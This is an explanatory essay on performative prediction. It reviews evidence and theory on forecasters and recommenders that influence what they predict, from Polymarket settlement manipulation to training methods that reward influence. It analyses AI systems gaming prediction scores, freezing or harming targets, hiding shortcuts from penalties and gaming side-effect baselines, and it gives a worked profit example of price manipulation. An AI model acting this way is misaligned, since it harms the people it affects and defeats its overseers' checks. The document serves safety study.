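Two experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down in about 1,250 people's feeds. After ten days, feelings towards the other party had shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned nearly 5,000 US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased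 engagement and made some political opinions more conservative, but switching away from it did not have the opposite effect on opinions. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this partly to users continuing to follow conservative activists they had found through the algorithm. Neither switch significantly affected hostility between parties.

The study by Gauthier and colleagues comes closest to what Russell describes, because a company's own algorithm produced a lasting change. But it doesn't show that the change made users more predictable, or that the algorithm favoured those posts for their later effects rather than their immediate appeal. Russell's claim about deployed systems is plausible but unproven. A platform could test it by randomly assigning users to a recommender trained on immediate clicks or one trained on long-term engagement. After some months, it would switch both groups to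 the same feed and compare how accurately a single model could predict each group's clicks.

### People who think an AI has predicted their choice

Belief in a prediction can change behaviour even if people never learn what the prediction was. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this using Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Participants could take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A contained $1. Box B contained $3 if an AI system had supposedly predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. Participants knew that the contents were already fixed, so taking both would always earn them $1 more. But someone who thinks the AI predicts well might take only Box B, reasoning that people who do so usually find $3 in it.

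People in two studies were more likely to give up a certain dollar by taking only Box B when they wrongly thought an AI had made a prediction. In the first study, of 200 people, 41 per cent took only Box B when they thought this, compared with 26 per cent when they thought a random wheel had decided the contents. In the second, of 601 people, the figures were 42 to 45 per cent and 15 per cent. Across both studies, believing that an AI had made a prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39.

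The effect also occurs when a human expert makes the prediction. Another 303 people considered similar choices in everyday settings, such as a job interview. They chose the equivalent of taking only Box B in 10.6 per cent of cases when there was no prediction, 26.7 per cent when an AI had made one and 36.6 per cent when a human expert had.

In a final study, 201 people played five rounds and learned the result after each. The supposed AI always predicted that people in one group would take only Box B and that people in the other would take both boxes. Its predictions never changed, but their overall accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent. Naito and Shirado describe this as consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy. A simpler explanation is that people responded to the payoffs. If the AI always predicts "both boxes", Box B is always empty, and people who notice this should take both to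 get the dollar in Box A. Accuracy did rise in that group and stayed roughly level in the other.

Even so, the result illustrates the problem with rewarding accuracy. By the last round, always predicting "both boxes" was right about 69 per cent of the time, and always predicting "only Box B" was right about half the time. A predictor scored on accuracy would therefore do better to predict "both boxes", even though this leaves participants with at most $1, while predicting "only Box B" leaves them with at least $3.

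### Betting on a price and then moving it

A prediction market pays people for being right about an event, which can give them a reason to influence the event. Its contracts typically pay $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 70 cents implies a probability of about 70 per cent. In February 2026 Polymarket, a market that runs on a public blockchain, launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute window is at or above its price at the start. A new window opens every five minutes. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) presents evidence that some traders bought these contracts and then traded Bitcoin in the last few seconds of the window to make their side win.

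The contract originally settled on a single reading of Bitcoin's price, combined from many exchanges. The price on Binance, the largest exchange, stays very close to that reading. Bitcoin moves by less than 0.07 per cent in a typical window, so a small price change at the end can decide the result. Suppose a trader holds 50,000 "up" contracts and Bitcoin is just below its starting price. Buying $2 million of Bitcoin might raise the price above that level and make the contracts worth $50,000. If the trader then sold the Bitcoin at a 0.1 per cent loss, they would lose only $2,000 on the trade.

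Dai and colleagues also modelled who loses money from this. Bitcoin dealers know that a late purchase may be an attempt to move the price, so they raise their prices less than they would for a purchase that probably reflected real information. This makes the final price less informative. It also hurts ordinary people who hold "up" contracts, because genuine late buying lifts the price less. In one example, an ordinary buyer pays 50 cents for a contract that pays out only 47 per cent of the time.

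The study looked for manipulation by combining more than 60 million contract trades with Binance records from July 2025 to April 2026. Before the launch, trading in the last ten seconds of each five-minute window looked like trading in the rest of the window. After it, the typical imbalance between buying and selling on Binance in those seconds, relative to the rest of the window, was 50 per cent larger. The increase was about 3.9 times as large in the 6 per cent of windows where the contract was still close to even odds, when trades on Binance were most likely to change the outcome. In those windows, about a quarter of the final price movement reversed within ten seconds, as expected if the trades carried no real information.

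Dai and colleagues then classified as manipulated the 10% of windows with the most unusual bursts of trading at the end. The table shows how often the less likely side won, with and without a push in its favour. The right-hand columns cover August to October 2026, after Polymarket changed how it settled the contracts.

| Market's probability for the favourite | Underdog wins, normal window | Underdog wins, push in its favour | After change, normal window | After change, push in its favour |
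|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 41.4% | 65.4% | 46.3% | 23.5% |
| 60–70% | 29.1% | 68.3% | 32.9% | 16.0% |
| 70–80% | 17.7% | 54.3% | 24.4% | 22.5% |
| 80–90% | 8.7% | 54.4% | 13.2% | 12.0% |
| 90–100% | 1.0% | 34.2% | 2.0% | 2.5% |

When the market gave one side at least a 90 per cent chance, half of the attempts to manipulate the result went against that side, and a third of those succeeded. The manipulators made the result easier for themselves to predict but harder for everyone else. Loading a coin improves a prediction score by making the outcome certain, whereas a bet pays most when the trader is right and the market is wrong. A trader can gain at most 5 cents on a 95-cent contract, but 95 cents on a 5-cent contract.

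The win rates alone don't prove intent, because a large order can move the price whatever the reason for it. One innocent explanation is that dealers who had sold contracts were buying Bitcoin to protect themselves. Dai and colleagues reply that dealers have little to protect against when a contract's result is almost certain, and that such purchases should build up over the window instead of happening all at once.

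The change in the settlement rule provides stronger evidence. In August 2026, weeks after the press reported the study's first version, Polymarket began settling contracts on an average price. By mid-August the average covered 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds had only a sixth of its former effect on the result. The extra imbalance at the close, which had been 30 per cent in the months before the change, fell to 13 per cent, and the remaining pushes no longer raised the underdog's chances. A fifteen-minute contract that also settled on a single price had shown an increase of only about 7 per cent, probably because Bitcoin has more time to move well away from its starting price.

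The study's estimates of who profited are less certain. It identified 821 likely manipulators among about 243,000 accounts. These accounts made $8.2 million in manipulated windows and roughly broke even in other windows, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the manipulated windows. But Dai and colleagues selected the 821 accounts for having made at least $2,000 across five or more manipulated windows. Some were probably just lucky, and lucky traders would also tend to break even in other windows.

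### Pressure on a reporter

People who can't change an event may still be able to change the report that settles a bet on it. On 10 March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground outside Jerusalem. According to Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026), gamblers had staked more than $14 million on a Polymarket question about when Iran would strike Israel, and intercepted missiles did not count. People who had bet against a strike that day stood to lose because of Fabian's report that a warhead had reached the ground.

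In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (2026), Fabian described what followed. Strangers asked him to correct the report, and someone circulated a fake screenshot in which he appeared to agree. Another journalist told him that an acquaintance had offered a share of the winnings for getting the story changed. One man wrote that Fabian would cost him and others $900,000 and that they would spend at least as much to "finish" him. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the threats frightened Fabian enough that he considered revising the report, but he stood by it and went to the police.

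The gamblers were trying to alter the measurement, like a system that covers its own camera. The missile had already landed, but a false correction would have paid them as much as a real interception.

### AI forecasters with money at stake

By July 2026, AI systems were trading on these markets too. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes systems that guide a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, through a long research process. One that Alexander tried produced a forecast with 212 sources in five minutes for $8. The founder of one company told him that its system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a US prediction market. Another founder reported beating the stock market by 25 per cent.

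An AI system that trades for profit has the same financial incentive as the people who pushed the price of Bitcoin, and one with access to an exchange could place the same orders. But no one has shown that an AI system caused any of the manipulation described here. The blockchain records which account made each trade but not whether a person or a program controlled it, and a program may only be following a strategy that a person wrote. A system trained on the profits from its own trades would get practice at changing the outcomes it predicts, unlike one trained on questions that have already been settled.

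## Which training methods lead a predictor to influence its target

Two systems with the same prediction objective can learn different behaviour if one learns from its own trades and the other from questions that are already settled, because only the first can be rewarded for influencing the outcome.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish having an incentive from learning to follow it. In their terms, an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve a learner's performance. It is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up that behaviour more often than by chance, and hidden if it would not. For example, a model could improve its test results by memorising the answers, but engineers hide this incentive by keeping the test data out of training. A learner with too little capacity or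 training may also fail to act on a revealed incentive, so good behaviour doesn't prove that an incentive is hidden.

Their experiments concern auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a learner's data that its own outputs cause.

### What gradient descent gives credit for

Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, calculates how a small change to each of the model's parameters would affect the loss, then adjusts them all slightly to lower it. In a fixed historical dataset, the outcomes are already recorded, so the model can lower its loss only by moving its forecasts towards them.

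When a system trains on live events, the outcomes can respond to its forecasts. If a forecast p leads to a probability f(p), a small increase in p changes the expected Brier loss at the rate

2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p)

where f′(p) is the number of points by which the outcome's probability moves per point of forecast. The first term comes from the forecaster's error and the second from its influence on the outcome. Ordinary gradient descent waits for the outcome y and then differentiates (p − y)² as if y were a constant. The result, 2(p − y), averages out to the first term alone, so influence earns no credit even though it exists.

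In the earlier example, the only accurate forecast is 70 per cent, and the event's probability moves a quarter of a point for each point the forecast moves. The best-scoring forecast is 80 per cent, which raises the probability to 72.5 per cent. At that forecast the two terms are 0.15 and −0.15, which cancel, so a method that used both would stay there. Ordinary gradient descent uses only the first term, so it moves the forecast back down to 70 per cent.

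Many reinforcement learning methods do include the second term, even though no one calculates it. They try different forecasts and make the ones that score well more likely. A forecast that scored well because it changed the outcome gets the same credit as one that scored well because it was accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that policy gradients, a common method of this kind, would therefore lead to the performative optimum. Q-learning would too, if it tried forecasts at random and learned the average score of each.

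A system might also use one forecast to make a later one easier. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, has argued that gradient descent does little to reinforce this strategy. Suppose a network gives a slightly worse answer to one question, and this makes the next question easy. The first update weakens the part of the network that produced the worse answer. The second strengthens the part that answered the easy question, which may be a different part that did nothing to make it easy. The manipulation should disappear unless the same part produces both answers.

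### Self-fulfilling forecasts from repeated retraining

A system can settle on a self-fulfilling forecast even if its training gives no credit for influence. Suppose a developer repeatedly retrains a model on the outcomes that followed its last forecast, so that each new forecast equals the probability the previous one produced. Starting from 80 per cent in the example above, the forecasts fall to 72.5, 70.6 and 70.2, approaching 70. The expected loss rises from 0.205 to 0.210, so retraining moves the model away from the forecast that scores best.

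In the bank example, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent were all accurate once announced. Retraining from a first forecast of 55 per cent leads down to 10 per cent, and retraining from 65 per cent leads up to 90. The bank's chance of survival then depends on the first forecast. Retraining may also never settle on an accurate forecast. If the outcome falls by more than a point for each point the forecast rises, each new forecast overshoots the accurate one by more than the last.

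No-regret learning leads to accurate forecasts for a similar reason. Regret is the gap between a forecaster's score and the score a better-informed expert would have got on the same outcomes. When a forecaster keeps predicting 80 per cent, the event happens 72.5 per cent of the time. An expert that predicted 72.5 per cent would have had an average loss 0.0056 lower on those outcomes, and this regret builds up until the forecaster stops predicting too high a probability. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that average regret goes to zero in the long run exactly when average prediction error does.

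This result depends on scoring the expert against outcomes that the forecaster caused. Another definition of regret scores each alternative forecast against the outcomes that forecast would have caused. Under that definition, only forecasters that approach the performative optimum have no regret in the long run. Knowing that a method is "no-regret" therefore isn't enough to tell whether it rewards influence.

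### Two tests with a hidden incentive

Krueger and colleagues built two simple tests in which a learner can do better later by doing worse now. In the supervised test, the learner predicts two random numbers at every step, and the loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero and normally have a variance of 1, but the first is exactly zero if the learner's previous prediction for the second was above 0.5.

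If the learner honestly predicts zero for both numbers, its loss averages 1 per number, or 2.0 per step. If it keeps predicting just over 0.5 for the second number, its loss averages about 1.25 on that number and zero on the first. Each false prediction adds 0.25 to the current step's loss and takes 1.0 off the next step's.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. The rewards are:

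| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round and 1 less in the next, so an agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round and one that always defects averages −0.5. The agent's assigned goal is to maximise only its immediate reward, so it passes the test by defecting. Such a myopic learner has no incentive to change its future data, because any benefit would come later.

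Learners given ordinary training almost always passed both tests. Population-based training runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Adding it to ordinary training left the loss and the rewards unchanged, but learners in large populations often failed both tests.

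In the supervised test, this outer procedure ranked learners by their loss on the last step of each interval. If a learner had predicted more than 0.5 for the second number on the step before, the first number was easy to predict on the last step, so the learner tended to rank well and get copied. A learner could first make such a prediction by chance while fitting noisy targets. Failures were more common with larger populations, which are more likely to contain a lucky outlier, and with shorter intervals, which give more rounds of copying.

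Population-based training also failed when the interval was a single step, even though it then compared only immediate results. Krueger and colleagues suggest this happens because a learner's current behaviour is correlated with its recent behaviour. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time, so its reward is higher now. In a group of cooperators, an agent that switches to defecting earns more than the others for one round, but in the next round its earlier defection reduces its reward to −0.5, while the others earn 0.

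The researchers tested the two explanations separately. When they replaced the copying procedure with one that credited each learner with its summed rewards over the interval, agents learned to cooperate only if the interval was longer than one step. They then tried Q-learning on immediate rewards, with no outer procedure. Most defections followed defections and most cooperation followed cooperation, so the two moves could end up with similar average rewards. The agent mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, but only when the researchers gave it a particular first memory and starting state. Otherwise it always defected. The second effect is therefore fragile, but it means that a system trained only on immediate rewards can still behave as if it valued later ones.

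### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. If there are more copies than steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns before the next round to a copy it has influenced. In the supervised test, a learner that makes the false prediction still incurs the extra loss of 0.25, but the 1.0 reduction in loss goes to another learner, so selection works against the false prediction.

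With swapping, no Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time, and failures in both tests fell to nearly the level seen in ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten learners swapped at every step, in which agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

It did not work in a simulation of a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted which article each user would click, and its prediction determined the top article on the page. Showing an article to one type of user always increased that type's interest in similar articles. Users also became more likely to return if the top article interested them, and less likely if it didn't. The network could therefore improve its accuracy by predicting better, by changing users' interests, or by driving away users who were hard to predict.

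Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each and selected for accuracy every ten steps. Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, a site typically had only one type of user left. Part of the faster change came from faster learning, so the researchers also compared recommenders at the same accuracy. Selection led to more change above 60 per cent accuracy and less at low accuracy.

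The simulation had these effects on users built in, so it shows only that selection can amplify them. The pattern also depended on starting with a roughly even mix of users and on that mix changing faster than users' interests did. Context swapping didn't significantly reduce the changes when selection was on, and it mainly made learning harder when selection was off. Krueger and colleagues think swapping doesn't suit this setting because the copies of the site diverge, so each swap gives a recommender an audience that needs different recommendations. Real communities would presumably differ even more than the copies do.

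### Four routes to influence

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists four ways a predictor could learn to use its influence even if nobody trains it on the effects of its predictions. One of them is population-based training.

The model may itself search over possible forecasts and choose the one with the best expected score. A designer might build in this search, or training might produce it because searching helps with hard questions. Such a model can influence its target even though gradient descent treats outcomes as constants, because the model compares the forecasts itself. But a model can also search for the most accurate answer without aiming for a high score, so this kind of influence requires that aim as well as the ability to search.

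Influence could also come from selection outside gradient descent, as in Krueger and colleagues' tests. Hudson gives economic competition as another example. If customers buy whichever forecasting service has the best record, a service whose forecasts make events more predictable may outsell its competitors, even if its developer trained it only on old data.

A model trained only on historical data may generalise badly to a world that its forecasts can affect. Its forecasts can't change historical data, so three different models could give the same answers during training: one that ignores its influence, one that searches for self-fulfilling forecasts, and one that searches for the most predictable outcome. A developer can't tell from the data which one they have built. Which one training tends to produce is an open question, and it may depend on which is simplest for a network to represent.

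Finally, Hudson suggests that a predictor might come to influence its target if developers build powerful models without gradient-based updating. For example, an evolutionary search, which copies and mutates whole models and keeps the best performers, would resemble population-based training without the gradient descent.

Hudson also describes an intensive care unit where the training method has an unusually large effect. The unit gives extra care to any patient whose predicted chance of dying is above 70 per cent. For one type of patient, the real chance is 90 per cent without extra care and 20 per cent with it, so no forecast is accurate. Gradient descent keeps pushing the forecast back across the threshold, because any forecast below it is too low and any forecast above it is too high. With small updates and the Brier loss, the forecast would stay near 70 per cent and the death rate would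 also average 70 per cent, because errors in the two directions must balance.

A system that found the best-scoring forecast would announce exactly 70 per cent every time. Nobody would get extra care, and 90 per cent of the patients would die. That forecast has an expected Brier loss of 0.13, compared with 0.41 for one just above the threshold. The method that optimises better is more dangerous, though neither is acceptable here, since giving everyone extra care would cut deaths to 20 per cent.

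### The Predict-O-Matic

Demski explored these questions in a short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), about a machine that learns to predict almost anything. An intern at the company worries that several different predictions might each come true if announced, so the machine will have to choose among them somehow. A mathematician answers that training only moves each prediction towards what happened and doesn't search for a strategy that scores well. The predictions might therefore never become self-fulfilling and could cycle instead. An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, where traders can profit by causing surprising events. Demski later wrote that no character had the whole answer.

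Two days after the story appeared, *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (John_Maxwell, 2019) argued that a machine with no special awareness of itself would not make self-fulfilling prophecies by default. Its picture of the world might include the Predict-O-Matic, but it would treat that device like any other object. It also couldn't use its answer as evidence while working the answer out. Ordinary prediction doesn't include a check for whether the answer would still be true once published. Maxwell illustrates that check with a stock analyst who plans to write that a company is overvalued, realises that publishing the column would lower the price, and looks for a column that would still be true after publication.

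Maxwell offered $100 for a clear account of what could go wrong. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, replied that training favours simple models. He argued that a network that had learned about itself from its data would hold the same information twice, once in the machinery that makes its predictions and once in its description of that machinery. Using one copy for both would be simpler, and the network would then represent the device in its picture of the world as itself. Maxwell answered that a file-compression program gets no special advantage when it compresses its own source code. Hubinger replied that training produces all of a modern network's prediction machinery, with none of it hard-coded, so the pressure towards simplicity applies to that machinery too.

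Lukas Finnveden, also commenting on the post, identified another source of disagreement. Maxwell was imagining a machine trained on a fixed set of past situations and outcomes, while Finnveden was imagining one that makes predictions about the real world and learns from what happens next. Trial-and-error training of the second kind would favour a machine that took its own effects into account. Finnveden warned that developers might think they were doing ordinary supervised learning when their procedure had become closer to reinforcement learning.

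Vanessa Kosoy showed that a machine could drift towards a self-fulfilling prophecy without modelling itself. Suppose that predicting A makes A happen 99 per cent of the time, and predicting B makes B happen every time. The machine assumes that its predictions have no effect, and predicts each outcome as often as it has seen it happen. If it predicts B half the time, B happens 50.5 per cent of the time, so it starts to predict B slightly more often. If a developer retrained it on fresh data each round, it would predict B about 82 per cent of the time after 100 rounds and 98 per cent after 300. The machine moves towards B because always predicting B is the only forecast that matches its own results, though from outside this looks like a preference for certainty.

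A commenter called Bunthut won the prize for arguing that the machine doesn't need to simulate itself in detail. It might have a rough model in which the box on the desk always makes a certain kind of self-fulfilling prophecy. It could then work out what such a box would predict and output that prediction, which would make the model correct. Maxwell came to agree that self-awareness isn't necessary. Two machines with no model of themselves could still reach a self-fulfilling forecast together if each received the other's predictions.

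Preventing a predictor from modelling itself therefore looks like weak protection. Finnveden's distinction seems more useful, because a developer can check whether the system is ever trained on outcomes it has influenced, but it is hard to check what information a large network contains about itself.

### Myopia within a single forecast

A system can ignore its effect on later forecasts and still manipulate the one it is making. Language models write in tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token affects what can plausibly follow. A fully myopic language model would have to choose each token without regard to how easy the next ones will be to predict.

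Suppose a model is predicting a news page. With 90 per cent probability the page continues as an ordinary article, whose next 100 tokens have an average log loss of 2. With 10 per cent probability it continues as a standard legal notice, whose tokens have an average loss of 0.01. A model that is myopic about tokens gives the two openings probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent. A model that could choose the text to minimise the total loss would always begin the legal notice, because the loss for the whole passage, including the opening, would be about 3.3 instead of 200. It could do this even if its objective did not include the loss on the next page.

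Ordinary pretraining doesn't reward a model for influencing the text it predicts, because people have already written that text. Training does shape the model's internal calculations at one token to help it predict later tokens, but those calculations don't change the text.

Reinforcement learning on complete answers removes this protection. The model writes its own text, and the final score usually gives credit to every token in it. Developers of forecasting agents want this because an early search that leads to an accurate forecast should get credit. But an early action that made the forecast accurate by changing the event or the record of it would get credit too.

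### How developers train forecasting models now

Most recent forecasting models learn from questions whose answers are already known. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that gives a probability for each question and receives the negative Brier loss as its reward. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) applies a similar method to a smaller model, using about 50,000 generated questions and 2,000 from the forecasting site Metaculus. For open-ended questions, the reward includes a bonus for a correct answer, because the Brier score alone gave little signal on hard questions.

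In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) gave a model only information from before each event and rewarded it once the event had resolved. Its Brier score improved by 27 per cent, and it outperformed a model seven times its size. Proper scoring rules all favour honesty, but the choice between them still matters because they can give different learning signals when training data are limited (*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, 2026).

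In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to do its own research as well as make forecasts. It learned from 1,028 Polymarket events and forecast most of them on several dates. On each date, it could search only news articles published by then. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), generates several forecasts for the same question and makes the better-than-average ones more likely. On one set of later questions, the best version cut the Brier loss from 0.731 to 0.626.

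GRPO is a kind of policy gradient, so it could reward influence if the agent's forecasts affected outcomes. Training on old questions prevents this because a forecast can't affect an event that ended months earlier, and the agent's tools only search, read and calculate. Ye and colleagues' proof that their version of GRPO rewards honest probabilities also assumes that the outcome doesn't depend on the forecasts. They found that another common version, which divides rewards by their spread within the group, can favour the wrong probabilities even when that assumption holds, so a miscalibrated forecaster hasn't necessarily learned to influence anything.

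A predictor can't influence the answers to old questions, but it may be able to influence the answers if developers train it on live ones. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) describes a system called FutureWorld, in which a model researches questions that are still open and receives its reward after they resolve. This avoids the risk that the model already knows the answers, but it also means the model makes its forecast before the event. The forecast can then affect the event if the developer publishes it or trades on it, but not if nobody sees or acts on it until the event is over.

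GRPO would weaken the incentive to influence outcomes on questions that are still open, but it wouldn't remove it. GRPO scores each forecast relative to the others in its group. Suppose the developer publishes one forecast from each group. If publishing it makes the event more predictable, every forecast in the group benefits because they are all scored on the same outcome, so the published one gains no advantage. It could still gain an advantage by moving the outcome towards itself and away from the others. Suppose training uses a Brier loss, the event's probability responds linearly to the published forecast, and the other forecasts are at the fixed point, where a published forecast equals the probability it produces. Then the published forecast gains an advantage only if the probability moves by more than half a percentage point for each percentage point change in the forecast.

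Training agents to follow a question over time may remove another protection. In one version of AlphaBet, the agent keeps a notebook from one forecast date to the next, but each forecast gets credit only for its own score. Ye and colleagues leave crediting earlier steps for later results to future work. Doing so on old questions would only teach the agent to take better notes, but on live questions it would also reward an early forecast for making the event easier to predict by the next date.

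Forecasts can also feed back to the forecaster through market prices. Kevin Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, built an agent that prompts existing models and gives them the current market price when a question comes from a prediction market. Adding the price substantially improved its forecasts on those questions. Murphy tested the agent on past questions, where the prices were already fixed. In live use, a price might partly reflect the agent's own earlier forecasts, which it would then treat as independent evidence. Some of the test questions ask whether a share price will rise, and a forecast that moved the market could change the answer.

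Ye and colleagues chose their final model by how well it predicted past events, which it couldn't have affected. If they had instead released several versions and kept the one that predicted best after release, they could again have rewarded a model for influencing the events it predicted.

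## Why greater capability makes the problem harder

A forecasting agent that can only search the news and do sums has little power over an election, however its developers train it. An agent that could run companies, write persuasive articles or break into computers would have far more. Several writers on AI safety argue that a prediction objective therefore becomes more dangerous as the system pursuing it becomes more able. The argument has five premises:

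1. A system's prediction score improves when its target becomes easier to predict, as well as when its forecasts become more accurate.
2. A more capable system has more ways to change the target, or the record of it, and can work out in advance what more of them would do.
3. Some of the best-scoring ways are extreme ones that the designers never thought of, so they haven't ruled them out.
4. The score compares a forecast with what happened. What would have happened if the system had left the target alone never appears in the data, so the score includes no charge for interference.
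5. The system picks its actions for their effect on its score.

If all of this is true, a more capable system is more likely to reach a degenerate optimum, and its designers are less able to prevent that by forbidding particular actions. Most of the disagreement is over whether trained systems choose actions to raise their score.

### What an expert forecaster has left to gain

As a system gets better at forecasting, its incentive shifts towards interfering with what it predicts. For an outcome with an entropy of 0.6, a weak forecaster whose probabilities have a divergence of 0.4 from the true ones has an expected log loss of 1.0, the sum of the two. It can remove 40 per cent of that loss by forecasting better. A strong forecaster with a divergence of 0.01 can remove less than 2 per cent of its loss that way. The rest comes from the uncertainty of the outcome, which the forecaster can reduce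 only by changing the outcome.

Some of that uncertainty may reflect what the forecaster doesn't know. Someone watching a coin toss gives heads a 50 per cent chance, but a machine that measured the coin's speed and spin as it left the hand might usually call it correctly. If a very capable predictor could do the same with people, it would gain less from interfering than a mediocre one would. This seems a fair objection to the argument when the forecasts are short-range. It is weaker for long-range forecasts, because in a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny measurement errors grow until even an excellent model predicts poorly.

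### Solutions that nobody foresaw

Suppose that one in a million of the plans available to a system would freeze its target, and that the system picks plans at random, compares them and keeps the one that scores best. If it compares 1,000 plans, it has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding one that freezes the target. With a million plans the chance is 63 per cent, and with ten million it is almost certain to find one. The objective is the same in each case, but people who tested the weakest version would probably see nothing wrong.

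Maier, Maier and David argue more generally in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) that developers can't write down exactly what they want, so they train on an approximation. Under strong optimisation, a small gap between the two can turn into a large failure, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Because nobody can tell beforehand where this will happen, Maier et al. want to limit how hard developers optimise general-purpose AI. The mathematical results they cite show that such a failure is possible, and they present their view that it is the likely default for real systems as a judgement. The claim depends less on judgement for prediction scores, because the loaded coin is already an example of an optimum that defeats the purpose.

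Maier and colleagues also point out that a system with more power to change its surroundings has a greater effect on its own data. A forecaster may gain this influence just by having a good record. Few depositors would act on an unknown newsletter's warning about a bank, but many would act on one from a system whose last ten warnings had been right.

The data don't show what the system has damaged. A system that forecasts the number of fish in a lake and also directs the fishing boats could empty the lake and forecast zero. The records would then show no fish and a perfect forecast. To see that anything was wrong, someone would have to know how many fish there would have been otherwise, which no sensor measured because it never happened.

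### Dead people are easy to predict

Hudson writes that scoring rules favour more predictable outcomes, and that in the worst case this could threaten human existence, because "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one". This is an illustration in the introduction to a mathematical paper, not one of the paper's results. Hudson attributes the point to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), a study of how people might use powerful predictors safely, which Hudson co-wrote.

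If someone is equally likely to do any of eight things in the next hour, even a perfect forecaster has an expected log loss of ln 8, or about 2.08. For a corpse, the expected loss is close to zero. But killing someone makes other people harder to predict, at least for a while, because relatives drop their plans, the police investigate and neighbours move away. A system scored on a whole town would probably do worse after killing one resident, unless it could also control how everyone else reacted. The example therefore applies only to a system with enormous power, and a system somewhat short of that has a reason to leave people alone. The example also depends on how the system is scored, since a system that earned points for each correct forecast of a living person would do better to keep people alive and confined.

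Hubinger and colleagues also describe a pure predictor that they assume is myopic, so it would not turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its later forecasts. They add that it might still produce the actions of an agent that would do so, if it were predicting that agent.

### Why patches tend to fail

Designers can forbid the shortcuts they know about, but others may remain that work almost as well. In the video game with a pause button, an agent banned from pausing still had other moves that kept nearly all of the gain. A more capable system is more likely to find the shortcuts that remain. Suppose there are 100 ways to freeze a target and the designers have blocked 99. A system that picks one of the 100 at random has a 1 per cent chance of finding the one that still works, while a system that can compare all 100 will find it every time.

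Punishing a shortcut has a similar weakness if the system can hide what it does. Say that freezing the target is worth 50 points and the designers deduct 1,000 whenever they catch the system doing it. If they catch it one time in ten, the expected deduction is 100 points, which is more than the system gains. If the system gets better at hiding the shortcut and they catch it only one time in twenty-five, the expected deduction falls to 40 points, and the system comes out 10 points ahead on average.

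Broad restrictions are more robust than lists of forbidden actions. An agent without a controller can't pause the game, crash it or lose on purpose, and its designers don't have to anticipate each of these moves. But the agent also can't do the tasks they wanted it to use the controller for.

### Penalties for side effects

With a side-effect penalty, designers try to make a patch that covers everything. They deduct points according to how much the system changes the world, however it does so. They then have to choose a baseline, the state of the world to which they compare the actual one.

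The obvious baseline for measuring change is the starting state, but using it can reward a system for preventing change. Suppose a system forecasts the height of plants in a greenhouse and controls their water supply. The plants will grow 10 centimetres in a month if the system doesn't interfere. If the designers deduct a point for each centimetre of change from the starting height, the system loses 10 points by leaving the plants alone and none by cutting off the water. Stunted plants are also easier to forecast, so both the penalty and the prediction score favour cutting off the water.

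Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) studied this choice in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. They measured change by what it put out of reach. For a current state s and a baseline state b, one version of their penalty is the average over all states x of

max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0)

where R(s, x) is how easily the agent can get from s to x. Breaking a vase is costly under this measure because no state with an intact vase can be reached afterwards.

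Krakovna and colleagues tried several baselines in small simulated worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carried sushi towards a person who would eat it, and the agent's only task was to reach a certain square. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt because eating it could not be undone. They call this interference.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. It solved the sushi problem, since the person would have eaten the sushi anyway. It failed in another world, where a vase was about to fall off the end of a belt and the agent earned a reward for rescuing it. The agent lifted the vase off, collected the reward and put it back to be smashed, which restored the world to what it would have been without the agent.

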